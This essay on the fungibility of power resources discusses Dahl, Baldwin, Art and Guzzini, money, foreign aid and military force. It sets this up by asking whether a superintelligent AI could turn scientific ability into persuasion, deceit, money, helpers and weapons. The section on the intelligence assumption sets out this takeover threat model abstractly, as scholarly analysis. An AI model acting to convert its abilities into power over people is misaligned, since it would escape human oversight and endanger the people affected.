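# Fungibility of power resources, and whether intelligence is more fungible than the rest

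## What power, resources and fungibility mean

A power resource is anything that helps an actor get others to do what they would not otherwise do, such as money, weapons, information or skill. It is fungible if an actor can easily use it for different purposes. Political scientists took the term from law and economics, where it describes goods whose units are interchangeable, such as grain or coins. They have disagreed for decades about how well the term fits the resources of states.

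A state's missiles may deter a nuclear attack but do little to help it win a trade dispute. If an AI system excelled at science, would it also excel at gaining power over people, or would its ability, like the missiles, be of little use outside its own field?

### Power as a relation

Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957) defines A's power over B as A's ability to get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Political scientists cite this definition more often than any other. Under it, a policeman who sends traffic down a side street has power over the drivers, but a man on a street corner who "commands" them to keep to the right does not, because they would keep to the right anyway.

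Dahl turned the idea into a measure. Let p₁ be the probability that B does a certain thing if A acts, and p₂ the probability that B does it if A does nothing. The amount of A's power is then

M = p₁ − p₂.

His example is a teacher who wants a student, Jones, to read a particular book over the holidays. If the teacher does nothing, Jones has about a 1% chance of reading it. If the teacher asks politely and the chance doesn't change, M is zero. If the teacher threatens to fail Jones and the chance rises to 99%, M is 0.98. M can also be negative, as when a father asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn and the boy goes swimming because he was asked.

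The teacher and Jones also illustrate the other terms in which political scientists describe power, which David Baldwin sets out in *Power and International Relations*. *Scope* is the part of B's behaviour that A affects, which here is holiday reading and presumably not Jones's choice of friends. *Domain* is the set of actors whom A affects, here Jones and perhaps the rest of the class. (Dahl's 1957 paper uses "domain" for the source of A's power, but the later sense is now usual.) *Weight* is the probability of success, so a teacher whose threats work nine times in ten has more power, other things being equal, than one whose threats work three times in ten. The *means* is what A does to get the result, here a threat, though a prize might have worked too. Both sides also bear *costs*, since Jones gives up part of a holiday and the teacher risks a complaint to the dean. Some theorists would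 credit more power to an actor who gets its way at little cost to itself, or who can make others do things that are costly for them.

Most scholars who cite Dahl's definition do so to criticise it, as Drezner (2019) remarks in *Power*. The best-known complaint is that Dahl looked only at open decisions. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz pointed out in 1962 that an actor can also win by keeping an issue off the agenda, and Steven Lukes added in 1974 that an actor can shape what other people want. Baldwin answers in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that these objections apply to how Dahl studied power in one American city, not to his definition. That seems right, because if A keeps a proposal from reaching B, or changes what B wants, B still acts as B would not otherwise have acted. The definition therefore covers propaganda and agenda-setting as well as threats and bribes.

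### Having a resource and having power

A teacher's right to fail students is a resource. Dahl calls such resources the base of power and describes the base as inert, because someone has to exploit it, through a threat, a promise or actual use, before it changes anyone's behaviour. The result also depends on the other person. If a student has already decided to leave the university, the right to fail him gives the teacher no power over him. Guzzini (2010), in *Power analysis*, gives the example of a gun pointed at someone who wants to die, where the gun works but its owner has no power over that person.

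One therefore cannot list power resources without some idea of who is trying to get whom to do what. Baldwin compares the attempt to judging a hand of cards before knowing whether the game is poker or bridge. Planes carrying nuclear bombs may be worse than useless to a commander who needs conventional bombs at once and has no time to reload. The list also changes over time, since oil and uranium were not power resources before people had a use for them.

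The philosopher Peter Morriss called reducing power to resources the "vehicle fallacy". Keith Dowding thinks whether it is a fallacy depends on how one measures the resources. But Torsten Menge argues in *The role of power in social explanation* that access to resources does not amount to a stable capacity that would have its effect across a wide range of social conditions.

The distinction affects how we explain failure. The United States had far more weapons and money than its opponents in Vietnam, and lost. One explanation is that it had the power but lacked the skill or will to use it. Another is that its resources were wrong for the task, because resources that deter other countries from attacking the homeland do not necessarily help win over villagers in a distant country. Baldwin, in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), prefers the second explanation. His main reason, which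 is a good one, is that an analyst who can always blame weak leadership never has to admit that the original estimate of power was wrong.

Guzzini observes that Baldwin's approach leaves little room for prediction or for an overall picture of who governs, because the analyst must know the values and circumstances of everyone involved before calling anything a resource. Baldwin replies that analysts can define the situation as broadly or as narrowly as their purpose requires. "Trade talks between rich countries", for example, covers many cases but is still specific enough to say something useful about.

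### Fungibility, versatility and convertibility

Baldwin defines fungibility as the ease with which power resources useful in one issue area can be used in others. An issue area is a set of related policy questions, such as trade, defence or the environment. Money is the standard example, since the same euro can buy a haircut or a book. Baldwin expects money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats and promises to be among the more fungible political resources, but he holds that no political resource is nearly as fungible as money is in markets. Robert Art, another political scientist, thinks military force is more fungible than Baldwin does.

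Fungibility covers two properties that are easy to confuse. *Versatility* is how useful a resource is across many situations in its existing form. *Convertibility* is how easily a resource can be exchanged for a different one without losing much value.

A skilled negotiator has a versatile resource. The skill that helps her buy a house will probably help her settle a strike, and perhaps arrange a ceasefire. But she cannot trade the skill itself for a factory. She can sell her time, and so turn the use of her skill into money, but that is slower than a direct trade, and she still has the skill afterwards. A banknote, by contrast, is useful to its owner only for what other people will give in exchange for it.

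Writers on defence use both senses. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security, urges NATO to buy more fungible equipment, meaning versatile systems that work on several platforms and serve several kinds of mission. Such systems may cost more to buy but do more. Baldwin means convertibility when he writes that the owner of an oil field can easily turn it into a factory, whereas a country that can deter a nuclear attack will have trouble turning that ability into something like leadership of the developing world.

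The difference between versatility and convertibility matters because they fail for different reasons. Versatility depends on how similar the tasks are. If negotiating with a kidnapper had little in common with haggling over a house, the negotiator's skill would be less versatile than it looked, however many people wanted to hire her. Convertibility depends on other people. Someone must have what the resource's owner wants and be willing to trade it, and no law or rival must prevent the trade. A resource can therefore lose its convertibility overnight, for instance through a boycott, even if the resource itself hasn't changed.

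Drezner argues that resources are less fungible in a crisis, when an actor has to make do with what is at hand, and more fungible over longer periods. A government with a large economy and a small army cannot do much about an invasion next week, but it can build a larger army if it has ten years.

Fungibility is also separate from what happens to a resource when someone uses it. An owner can fire a missile or spend a banknote only once. Skill survives use and often improves with it. An actor can share information and still have it, although a secret may lose its value once enough people know it. A resource that serves few purposes may still be powerful if its owner can use it repeatedly or copy it many times.

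### Whether resources add up to a total

If resources are highly fungible, an analyst can add them together into a single figure for a country's power. A shortage of ships matters little to a country that can readily turn its wealth into ships, so the figure gives a fair idea of how the country will do in most disputes. If resources are not fungible, the figure is misleading. Guzzini points out that theories of the balance of power need something like this figure, because one cannot say that power is balanced without a common measure of it.

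Ray Cline, a former deputy director for intelligence at the CIA, produced such a figure for each of forty countries in *World Power Assessment* (1975). His formula was

power = (C + E + M) × (S + W),

where C stands for population and territory, E for economic capability, M for military capability, S for strategic purpose and W for the will to pursue a national strategy. The United States came out at 35 and the Soviet Union at 67.5. Baldwin's objection is that Cline hardly asks what the power is for. A reader learns that the Soviet Union had nearly twice as much of it and cannot tell whether that meant winning a war in Europe or getting a better price for wheat. The total also leans on judgements that have little to do with resources: Cline scored Soviet strategy at 0.8 and American strategy at 0.3, and those scores go into the part of the formula that multiplies everything else.

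Dahl doubted from the start that power could be added up into a total. If he told ten students to sit an examination on a Friday afternoon, they almost certainly would. The police in New Haven, Connecticut, where he taught, could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the legal limit. Dahl thought no one could say who had more power, because no scale combines what people do, how many of them do it and how likely they are to do it.

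Some of his evidence points the same way. With two colleagues, he ranked 34 United States senators by their apparent influence on foreign policy and, separately, on tax and economic policy, using votes from 1946 to 1954. Of the eleven senators in the top group on foreign policy, only three were also in the top group of twelve on taxes, about what chance would produce. Four were in the bottom group on taxes. Dahl admitted that the measure is crude. It is based on how often the Senate went the way a senator voted, so a senator who merely agreed with the majority, or waited to join the winning side, looks influential. The majority on foreign policy may just have been different people from the majority on taxes. His later study of New Haven, *Who Governs?* (1961), is better evidence because it looked at who actually got proposals adopted. It found that the most influential people in urban redevelopment,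 public education and party nominations were not the same.

The "lump" fallacy is Dahl's term for the mistake of treating power as a single substance that an actor has more or less of. Patrick Thaddeus Jackson, a scholar of international relations, illustrates it in *The Lump-of-Power Fallacy* (Duck of Minerva, 2006) with the example of President George W. Bush after the attacks of September 2001. A commentator had described Bush as "super-empowered" and able to ignore his advisers' calls for war. Jackson replies that Bush had gained the power to send troops abroad and enlarge the security services, but not the power to privatise Social Security or refuse a military response.

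Defenders of a single total for power answer that diplomats have always found some rough measure of who is strong. Guzzini grants that diplomats may agree on one, but says that such a measure is a convention, which lasts as long as the parties accept it. Another difficulty is that more money is almost always better, but more of another resource can be worse. Baldwin notes that having nuclear weapons hinders a country that wants one of its citizens elected Secretary-General of the United Nations. Even a better formula could not assign a single value to a resource that adds to power in one situation and subtracts from it in another.

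### The assumption about intelligence

Some writers use "intelligence" to mean skill at cognitive tasks such as proving theorems, writing programs or diagnosing an illness, which an examiner can test without asking what the skill is for. Others use it to mean the ability to achieve goals in many kinds of situation. This second meaning includes a good deal of power by definition, so an argument that switches from one meaning to the other assumes part of its conclusion.

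Many people who argue that advanced AI could endanger humanity assume that intelligence is more fungible than any resource a state has. They are thinking above all of superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. They assume that intelligence is versatile, so whatever makes the system good at physics or programming would also make it good at persuasion, strategy and deceit. They also assume that it is convertible, so the system could get the resources it lacked at first by using its intelligence to earn money, recruit helpers or design weapons. If both assumptions hold, a lead in intelligence soon becomes a lead in every kind of power, and the warning against treating power as a single lump would not apply to intelligence. But either assumption could fail without the other. A system that is brilliant in every field might still be unable to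 acquire resources, for example if nobody lets it open a bank account. Convertibility without versatility is also possible, since a system might earn a fortune in one narrow trade and be incompetent at everything else.

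## How money works as the standard of fungibility

Money buys more kinds of things, from more people and in less time, than any other resource. Baldwin's *Money and Power* (1971) distinguishes money from other assets in this way and treats the difference as one of degree. Even woodpecker scalps have served as money where people accepted them in order to exchange them for other things.

### What each function contributes

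As a *medium of exchange*, money removes the need for what economists call a double coincidence of wants. Without money, a dentist who wants a bicycle has to find a bicycle seller with toothache. With money, she can treat anyone who has toothache and use her earnings to buy from anyone selling a bicycle.

As a *measure of value*, money saves people from comparing goods pair by pair. Baldwin imagines an economy with 500,000 goods and no common unit. Each good has 499,999 prices, one in terms of each other good, which makes about 125 billion exchange rates. If people state every price in one of the goods, such as rice or gold, they need only 499,999 prices. Baldwin thinks the measure has to come before the medium of exchange, because someone who takes a thing only to pass it on must be able to estimate what others will give for it. John Maynard Keynes also put the unit first. *Love of Money*,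 a comparison of Keynes with the economist Carl Menger, notes that Keynes began his treatise on money with the unit in which people express debts and prices.

As a *store of value*, money lets its owner wait to spend it. The dentist can fill a tooth in March and buy the bicycle in August, or in ten years if inflation has not eroded her savings. Without money, a fishmonger would have to trade his catch within days for whatever was on offer. Waiting is especially useful to people who do not yet know what they will need, and economists list preparing for unknown needs among the main reasons for holding money.

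Sellers also accept money from strangers without asking where it came from, partly because the law protects them. Since *Miller v Race* (1758), English law has let a person keep a stolen banknote if they took it in good faith and gave something of value for it, whereas the buyer of a stolen bicycle generally has to give it back. If shopkeepers had to check the history of every note, spending money would be much slower.

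### Whether power is the money of politics

In the 1960s, the sociologist Talcott Parsons and the political scientist Karl Deutsch proposed that power does in politics what money does in markets. In *The Concept of Influence* (1963), Parsons described money and political power as specialised languages. Deutsch, who worked with him on the idea, called power the currency of politics. In the simplest case, which they compared to barter, a group supports a ruler in return for a particular decision, such as a new road. In a more developed system, they argued, citizens give general loyalty and leaders take general responsibility, and neither side matches each favour to a return.

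Parsons also compared leaders to bankers. A party leader can commit supporters' backing to projects they never specifically approved, just as a bank lends out part of its deposits. Either can be ruined if too many supporters or depositors withdraw at once.

Baldwin finds the banking comparison useful but rejects most of the other comparisons between power and money. Under Dahl's definition, power is a relation between people, whereas money is something a person has. Political power therefore resembles *purchasing power*, the ability to get someone to sell, which leaves open what in politics corresponds to money. An exchange of general loyalty for general leadership is also still barter, just as swapping a truckload of assorted fruit for a boatload of miscellaneous goods is barter on a large scale.

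Baldwin's main argument is that power has no standard unit of value. Deutsch granted that power is harder to measure than money but treated the difference as minor. Baldwin replies that "money without a standard measure" describes an economy before money, which is the situation people invented money to escape. Soldiers, tanks and votes are as easy to count as pigs or dollars, but people have not agreed on a common unit for their value, as they have by pricing pigs in dollars. A prime minister who owes a coalition partner a favour therefore cannot settle the debt in units that the partner could spend on somebody else. The two have to bargain over which favour would do, and they may disagree afterwards about whether it was enough.

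Baldwin suggests that the nearest thing to money in politics is a symbol of legitimate authority, such as a police badge, a judge's title or a vote. People respond to the symbol without knowing much about the person, so an impostor in police uniform can get people to obey for a while. But a badge works only on some people and for some purposes. Membership of the ruling party in a totalitarian state is closer to money, because it gives members power in homes, in shops and on the street. Baldwin suspects that limited government depends on keeping the scope of such symbols narrow, which would make the lack of a political equivalent of money a good thing.

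Votes in a legislature are a harder case for him than badges. Inside the chamber they work like a currency, because they are all worth the same and members trade them. But a member cannot save today's vote for next year or use it outside the chamber, and whoever trades for it usually gets only a promise.

Chazel (1964) also disputes Parsons's view, objecting in *Réflexions sur la conception parsonienne du pouvoir et de l'influence* that people use money as an instrument within their relations, whereas power creates its own relation, a hierarchy. The sociologist John Scott (2020) calls Parsons's work on the subject incomplete and inconsistent, but still builds on it.

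Raymond Aron, a French political thinker, also objected to the analogy, but in Guzzini's account his objection was about ends, whereas Baldwin's is about means. A firm can use euros to compare expanding abroad with cutting its costs at home, but a government has no such scale for comparing a safer border with the spread of its ideas abroad. Aron concluded that one cannot model states as maximising power in the way that economists model firms as maximising profit. Robert Art's reply, that leaders can roughly gauge one another's strength, doesn't answer this objection, because two governments can agree exactly on who has more tanks and still be unable to say how much safety a given amount of prestige is worth.

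Aron's contrast is a little too sharp, since money puts only things that are for sale on a common scale. A parent choosing between a better-paid job and more time with the children is in much the same position as the government. Money is also as much a convention as any measure of power, but millions of strangers follow it every day, and courts enforce debts stated in it.

### Where money falls short of the standard

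Money does not work everywhere or for every purpose. Baldwin points out that an American quarter will not work in a French vending machine, and that most people cannot buy nerve gas or certain kinds of friendship, however much money they have.

People also set limits on their own money. The sociologist Viviana Zelizer showed in *The Social Meaning of Money* (1994) that American families of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries earmarked their income, dividing it into separate funds with different rules for housekeeping money, a wife's pin money and gifts. A family that borrows at interest while it has savings set aside for a holiday is likewise treating equal sums as different things. The family can drop its own label whenever it wants, since any shop would take the holiday money. But how fungible a sum is depends partly on who holds it and under what rules. A trustee who spends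 a pension fund on himself can go to prison, and a department head with money left in the travel budget often can't use it to pay salaries.

Moreover, most wealth is not money. Suppose a house would fetch €400,000 if its owner had six months to sell it, but only €320,000 if he needed the cash next week. The house has a price in euros and willing buyers, but selling it quickly costs him a fifth of its value. In a thin market, one with few buyers, waiting may not help. The owner of a machine that makes one part for one manufacturer can sell it only to that manufacturer or for scrap.

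### Foreign aid as a measured case

A recipient can spend earmarked money as required and still end up with more to spend on other things. Suppose a government plans to spend $100 million of its own on schools, and a donor then gives it $20 million for schools. The government can spend the whole gift on schools, with receipts to prove it, while cutting its own school budget to $80 million and using the $20 million it saves for something else.

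To detect this, the donor would have to know what the government would have spent without the aid. *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid* (Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu, 1998) explains that past budgets are a poor guide because revenue in developing countries varies considerably from year to year, and several donors may be giving at once without coordinating. Even if the donor gave $150 million, the government could withdraw no more than its own $100 million.

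The three economists estimated how much of this goes on, using annual data on 14 developing countries from 1971 to 1990. In their model, a government treats a share φ of the aid for a sector as if it were ordinary revenue. The rest, 1 − φ, adds to spending in the sector as the donor intended. Let β be the part of an extra dollar of ordinary revenue that the government would spend on that sector. An extra dollar of aid for the sector then raises spending there by

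c = (1 − φ) + βφ.

The last term is there because some of the freed money comes back to the same sector. Solving for φ gives

φ = (1 − c) / (1 − β).

If φ is 0, the whole dollar stays in the sector the donor chose, while if φ is 1, that sector gets only β, the amount it would have got from a dollar with no conditions attached.

The economists estimated c and β by regression, controlling for income, infant mortality, schooling, the importance of farming and neighbours' military spending. The sector figures cover loans on easy terms but not grants, because the economists could not find comparable data on grants.

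| Sector | Rise in sector spending per dollar of aid (c) | Sector's share of an extra dollar of revenue (β) | Share of aid treated as ordinary revenue (φ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Agriculture | −0.05 | 0.03 | 1.08 |
| Transport and communication | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Governments thus treated about two-thirds of the aid for energy as ordinary revenue. They treated all the aid for agriculture that way, since the estimate of 1.08 is within the margin of error of 1. They spent almost all the aid for transport and communication on that sector. Feyzioglu and colleagues are unsure why, but they suggest two possible reasons. Lenders in this sector often require the government to pay part of the cost. Transport projects are also large and indivisible, and a government that had not planned to build a port has no port budget to cut.

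The results for education and health are much weaker. In the same set of estimates, φ is −0.60 for education and 1.33 for health, with margins of error wide enough to include anything from no diversion to complete diversion. The article still classes education as a sector where aid is fungible, based on a different method that gave 1.57 with data on public investment and −2.99 with data on central government spending. A share must be between 0 and 1, so I would not rely much on that finding.

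Donors had worried most that their money was paying for weapons. The study found no sign of this, though its estimates for defence are too imprecise to rule it out.

The results also depend on which countries are studied. In the 14 countries, a dollar of total aid raised government spending by 95 cents. In a larger sample of 38, it raised spending by 33 cents, and the rest went on lower taxes. In studies of single countries, Pack and Pack found no diversion between sectors in Indonesia but a great deal in the Dominican Republic. Devarajan, Rajkumar and Swaroop concluded in *What Does Aid to Africa Finance?* (1998) that aid to Sub-Saharan Africa may be partially fungible.

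Later work suggests that many of these estimates are too high. Van de Sijpe (2013), in *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?*, points out that some aid never passes through the recipient's budget. If a donor pays foreign teachers directly, aid to education goes up while the government's recorded spending on education stays the same. A researcher who lumps all aid together will wrongly conclude that the government diverted the money. Van de Sijpe separated the two kinds of aid and found that technical cooperation (mostly experts and training, and the bulk of aid to education and health) displaced little or none of the government's own spending. The results for aid that goes through the budget were less stable.

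Diversion affects the donor's power as well as the accounting. If φ is 1, the donor has no more influence over the school budget than if it had given the cash without conditions. The more fungible the aid is for the government, the less power the donor gets from earmarking it.

### A test for other resources

One can judge how convertible any other resource is by three conditions: there is a market where its owner can offer it, there is a unit in which both sides can state its worth, and someone is willing and free to take it. Oil meets all three unless an embargo stops buyers from taking it. A legislator's vote meets them only inside the chamber. A government's reputation for keeping its word meets none of them, because no other government can buy it.

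That reputation is useful in almost every negotiation, so a resource can fail the test and still be highly versatile. A resource may also convert indirectly, as skill does when its owner sells her time. Aid for schools can free other money that the recipient would have spent on them. An analyst who tracked only the donor's dollars would miss this, because those dollars are all spent on schools.

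## Baldwin and Art on whether military force transfers between issues

Military force is not very convertible, because a government cannot sell its ability to deter an attack the way it can sell oil. Force may still be useful outside war, and Baldwin and Art disagree about how useful. Baldwin set out the sceptical case in 1979. Art took the other side in *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force* (1996). Baldwin replied in *Force, fungibility, and influence* (1999), and Art answered in the same issue of *Security Studies* with *Force and fungibility reconsidered* (1999).

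### The paradox of unrealized power

Strong states often fail to get their way with weak ones, which Baldwin calls the "paradox of unrealized power". His examples include the American defeat in Vietnam, Arab states' defiance of the United States in the 1970s, and tiny Israel's great influence on American foreign policy. Someone who had counted only weapons and wealth would have predicted the wrong result each time.

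When a strong state fails to get its way, as the United States did in Vietnam, one can blame either poor conversion or low fungibility. In a card game, poor conversion would be playing a good hand badly, and low fungibility would be holding an excellent bridge hand when the game is poker.

When a seemingly powerful country fails, Baldwin prefers to blame the low fungibility of its resources rather than its leaders' lack of skill. He argues that blaming skill makes it easy to excuse a bad estimate of the country's power. He imagines someone who is puzzled that a country with so many two-headed goats and so much smog could have lost World War III, and who concludes that its leaders must have lacked skill. Guzzini likewise complains that such accounts blame failures on politicians and never on resources.

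Baldwin's other reason is that blaming conversion directs attention to the wrong person. If A threatens to beat B, and B refuses to obey because he is a masochist, an analyst who studies only A will look for faults in the threat and may never notice why B refused.

Baldwin accepts that leaders blunder, but he wants analysts to include the chance of a blunder in their estimate before the event. If an army would win 80% of the time under good generals and never under bad ones, and it has an even chance of getting good ones, its chance of winning is 40%, so a defeat should not puzzle anyone.

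Guzzini points out that this solution leaves only luck out of the estimate of power, once an analyst has included skill, motivation and the other side's values. "A won because A had more power" then means little more than "A won because A had what it took to win". This is a fair criticism of explanations that historians give afterwards, but it applies less to forecasts, because a forecaster has to commit to an estimate before knowing the result and can turn out to be wrong.

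### How an asset becomes a liability

A power resource that helps on one issue can be a liability on another. Baldwin remarks that a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened voters with nuclear attack would be certain to lose.

He takes a less fanciful case from the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose two hostile countries have missiles that can destroy each other's missiles on the ground. Whichever country fires first can disarm the other, so in a crisis each has a reason to fire first and knows that the other does too. Such missiles would be valuable in a war that their owner started, but they make the other country more likely to attack. Similarly, a stockpile of arms that deters one neighbour may start an arms race with another.

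Baldwin suspects that the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 had a drawback of this kind. The international relations scholars Keohane and Nye had written that military power helped the Soviet Union dominate Eastern Europe. Baldwin replies that the invasion may also have caused resentment that would weaken Soviet influence there in the long run, though he says he does not want to push the point too far.

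A resource that is useful on one issue can be a liability on another, which complicates any measure of fungibility. If the resource were merely useless on the new issue, its owner could ignore it. But governments cannot easily set an army aside, because other countries know it is there and react to it, even in talks that have nothing to do with war. A scale that runs from "no use elsewhere" to "just as useful elsewhere" therefore leaves out resources that do harm elsewhere.

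### Baldwin's burden of proof and his ranking

Baldwin asks which working assumption, high or low fungibility, would serve scholars best over the following decade. He proposes that they assume a resource works only in particular situations until someone finds evidence that it works more widely. Keohane and Nye also doubted that power was very fungible, but they started from theories that assumed it was and then looked for exceptions.

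When there is little evidence, an analyst's predictions depend more on how fungible they assume military force to be. Suppose a country with a large navy is about to negotiate beef tariffs, and nobody has studied whether navies help in such talks. An analyst who assumes high fungibility will expect the country to do well, while one who follows Baldwin will first ask about its beef market.

Baldwin bases his view on the American failure in Vietnam, the effect of the 1973 Arab oil embargo on American policy, and Schelling's demonstrations that small changes in a situation can turn an asset into a liability. He adds that scholars of his time routinely exaggerated fungibility, while hardly any exaggerated the importance of context. This last point is a good reason for scholars to correct their habit, but it is not evidence about how fungible resources are, and it would no longer apply if the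 habit changed.

Even if power resources generally have low fungibility, some can be more fungible than others. Baldwin suggests ranking them by how likely they are to be effective in most situations, on most people and over most kinds of behaviour. He puts money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats and promises near the top, and two-headed goats, smog, hula hoops and asses' jawbones near the bottom. He does not include force in either group. He also does not rank the items within each group, and the list is his expectation rather than the result of a study.

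In his later handbook chapter, Baldwin again names money, time and information as fungible resources because they are useful in many different situations. That makes them versatile, but not necessarily convertible into other resources. A government with plenty of time can wait out a strike, a siege or a trade negotiation, but it cannot exchange that time with another government for wheat.

### Whether force is the ultimate resource

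Many scholars have treated force as unlike any other form of power. Ray Cline, whose formula for national power Baldwin attacked, called war the "true end game" of international chess, and the political scientist Robert Gilpin called force the ultimate form of power. Baldwin objects that "ultimate" assumes all forms of power can be ranked on a single scale. He also notes that most states settle most of their disputes without using or threatening force.

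This second observation is weaker than it looks. People often give way because they expect a sanction, even if nobody mentions one. Guzzini discusses this as the "rule of anticipated reactions", a term from the political scientist Carl Friedrich. A small country might drop a claim to some islands because it knows what its neighbour's navy could do, and the record would show a peaceful settlement and no threat.

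But when a weaker state gives way, force is not necessarily the reason. Guzzini retells an example from Bachrach and Baratz in which a sentry points his gun at an intruder and orders him to halt, and the intruder does. If the intruder is himself a soldier, he may have halted because soldiers obey sentries, in which case he would have done the same if the gun had been unloaded.

Keohane and Nye made a more careful claim, that the state with superior force will prevail if there are no constraints on its choice of means. Baldwin answers that this should be treated as a hypothesis to test. He does not find it obvious that the American threat to use force in 1973 worked better than the Arab oil embargo. He also doubts that force is a single resource even within war. Nuclear, conventional and guerrilla war require different capabilities, and a country can be strong in one and weak in another. If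 force transfers imperfectly between kinds of war, one should expect it to transfer even less well to a dispute about tariffs.

### Spill-over

Art argues that force matters well beyond war, through spill-over and linkage. Spill-over happens when force deployed for a military purpose changes the conditions under which countries deal with other matters.

Western Europe after the Second World War illustrates how military force can aid economic cooperation. German armies had invaded France three times in seventy years, and French governments wanted to limit German steel production because steel could be used to make weapons. The United States then joined the North Atlantic alliance in 1949 and kept troops in West Germany. The troops were there for defence, but they also made a richer Germany less of a danger to France and made economic cooperation safer for Germany's neighbours. In 1950 the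 French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed that France and West Germany pool their coal and steel industries, and in 1951 they and four other countries signed a treaty to do so.

It is hard to tell how much the troops contributed, because France also needed German coal and the United States was giving both countries economic aid. To isolate the troops' effect, one would have to know what France would have done without them, just as a donor would have to know what a government would have spent on schools without the aid.

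One can also doubt whether spill-over is a form of fungibility at all. Baldwin defines fungibility by how easily an actor can *use* a resource in another issue area, and the American army did not go to Germany to bring about a coal and steel treaty. Baldwin accepts that unintended effects are real and important, and gives the example of the United States Federal Reserve affecting economies around the world when it raises interest rates for domestic reasons. He also says that a causal definition of power need not include intentions, so the troops in Germany could have given the United States power over French policy in Dahl's sense. But although spill-over is good evidence that force has wide effects, it is weaker evidence that a government can direct them, because a government that gets an effect as a by-product may be unable to produce it again when it wants to.

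### Linkage

Linkage means deliberately making a concession or threat in one issue area depend on another government's behaviour in a different one. With military force, it usually begins when government B wants something military from government A, such as protection. A wants something from B on another matter, and lets B know that the protection depends on it. B then weighs giving way against losing the protection, and considers whether A would really withdraw it.

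American relations with West Germany in the 1960s followed this pattern, with the United States using military protection to get help with its currency. It had more than 200,000 troops in West Germany, and their spending sent dollars abroad. Foreign central banks could exchange those dollars for American gold at a fixed price, and Washington worried that its gold would run out. It told the West German government that keeping the troops there depended on German help with the cost, which West Germany provided mainly by buying American weapons. In 1967 the president of the West German central bank, Karl Blessing, also promised in a letter not to exchange the bank's dollars for gold.

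Guzzini writes that a state can hardly use military means on its allies. The German case is an exception. The United States could not have attacked West Germany to make it support the dollar, but it could threaten to withdraw the troops it had stationed there.

The conditions for such a bargain are fairly strict. Baldwin measures a country's dependence on something by what it would lose by going without it. By this measure, a smoker who can quit at any time is not dependent on cigarettes. West Germany had no nuclear weapons and bordered the Soviet bloc, so it would have lost a great deal of security if the Americans had left. Sweden was outside the alliance and had sizeable forces of its own, so it depended less on the Americans and would have conceded less under the same threat.

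The threat must also be believable. Baldwin gives the example of a married couple in which the husband could survive a divorce better than the wife. This advantage is of little use to him if both are determined to stay married. The United States had its own reasons for staying in Germany, so the Germans could doubt that it would leave. Pressing an ally can also weaken its friendly leaders. In September 1966 Chancellor Ludwig Erhard, one of the most pro-American politicians in Bonn, asked President Lyndon Johnson for relief from the payments and got little. He lost office within months, and the dispute was one of several reasons.

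Linkage is a form of barter, because the United States needed a partner that both wanted protection and held a large stock of dollars. Governments can also link things other than force. A rich country can tie a loan to permission for a naval base, and a country with a canal can tie passage to almost anything. The success of linkage is therefore a reason to doubt the strictest version of Baldwin's view, because it shows that governments can trade across issue areas, but it does not show that force is easier to trade this way than loans or canal passage.

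### How much usefulness is enough

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "useful". Dahl's measure of power, how much A changes the probability that B will do something, helps to show why. Suppose a navy raises a state's chance of success by 60 percentage points in disputes over islands, and by 5 points in disputes over fishing, shipping, tariffs and votes at the United Nations.

Two people may agree about what happened in every dispute and still disagree about whether the navy is fungible. One may call it fungible because it helps in all five issue areas, while the other objects that it loses eleven-twelfths of its effect when the dispute is over tariffs rather than islands. Baldwin ranks resources by whether they are likely to be *effective* in most situations, which requires more than a small effect everywhere.

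If a navy raises a country's chance of success by 5 percentage points in each dispute, the country will win one more dispute in every twenty on average. That may be well worth having, particularly if the country has already paid for the navy. But a 5-point advantage is too small to let an analyst predict who will win a particular dispute about tariffs, and theories that rank countries by their total power need to make such predictions.

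### Whether a strong state's power is more fungible

Baldwin reports that Art and Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of the balance of power, both think that fungibility increases with the amount of power a state has, so a great power can apply its resources to more issues than a small state can. This view suits Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), which Baldwin counts among the works that add up the elements of national power to find out how power is distributed among states. Adding them up works best if the strongest states can move their resources freely between issues.

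Baldwin replies that rich people can buy more than poor people, but a rich person's dollar is no more fungible than a poor person's. Fungibility concerns the uses of a given amount of a resource, not how much more an actor can do with a larger amount. Baldwin thinks that Art and Waltz either confuse the two or rely on an argument that nobody has yet spelled out.

Suppose one could measure strength in units, and only a tenth of any country's military strength were useful in trade disputes. A great power with 1,000 units of military strength would bring 100 to a trade dispute and defeat a small trading nation with no army and 60 units of commercial strength. The great power's military strength transfers no better than any other country's, but it has enough to win anyway. An observer who saw it win on one issue after another could easily conclude, mistakenly, that its power was unusually fungible.

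One argument, however, might support Art and Waltz. Some things come only in large pieces. If a company costs €10 million, an extra million completes the purchase for someone who already has nine, but not for someone who has nothing else. Similarly, a country with one aircraft carrier may need to keep it near home, whereas a country with ten can send the tenth wherever it likes. What an owner can do with a given amount therefore depends partly on what else the owner has. Baldwin could answer that the buyer of the company is using ten million, not one. This seems right as a matter of definition, but in practice large stocks still have uses that many small stocks held by different people do not.

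### Whether states decide what counts

In Guzzini's view, convention among diplomats decides how a population of a billion people weighs against control of the currency that other countries hold in reserve, because the resources themselves don't determine it. If diplomats came to believe that cultural attraction mattered more than armies, countries with a widely admired culture would gain status and privileges, and governments would change their policies to match.

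Claims about power can therefore affect how states behave. In *The measure of power and the power of measure*, Guzzini gives the example of the United States under President George W. Bush, when the country's extraordinary power was cited as a reason why it had a special responsibility to intervene abroad and was exempt from the usual constraints.

The United Nations Security Council is another example of how agreement can make a resource more fungible. The main victors of the Second World War received permanent seats and vetoes, which they can use on many questions that have little to do with fighting, including the choice of a Secretary-General. Their wartime strength still gives them influence in other issue areas because the members wrote it into the rules. Guzzini's argument works well for status and bargaining of this kind but explains less about battle, where a tank can stop an infantry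 column whether or not the two sides agree on what tanks are worth.

### Skill and information

Baldwin and Art both treat fungibility as a matter of degree, but they differ over what to assume when evidence is lacking. Their answers matter for skill and information, the two resources closest to intelligence.

Baldwin ranks information near the top but also lists it among the resources that can become liabilities. For example, a negotiator who has secretly read the other side's instructions has an advantage, but loses it if the other side finds out and walks away.

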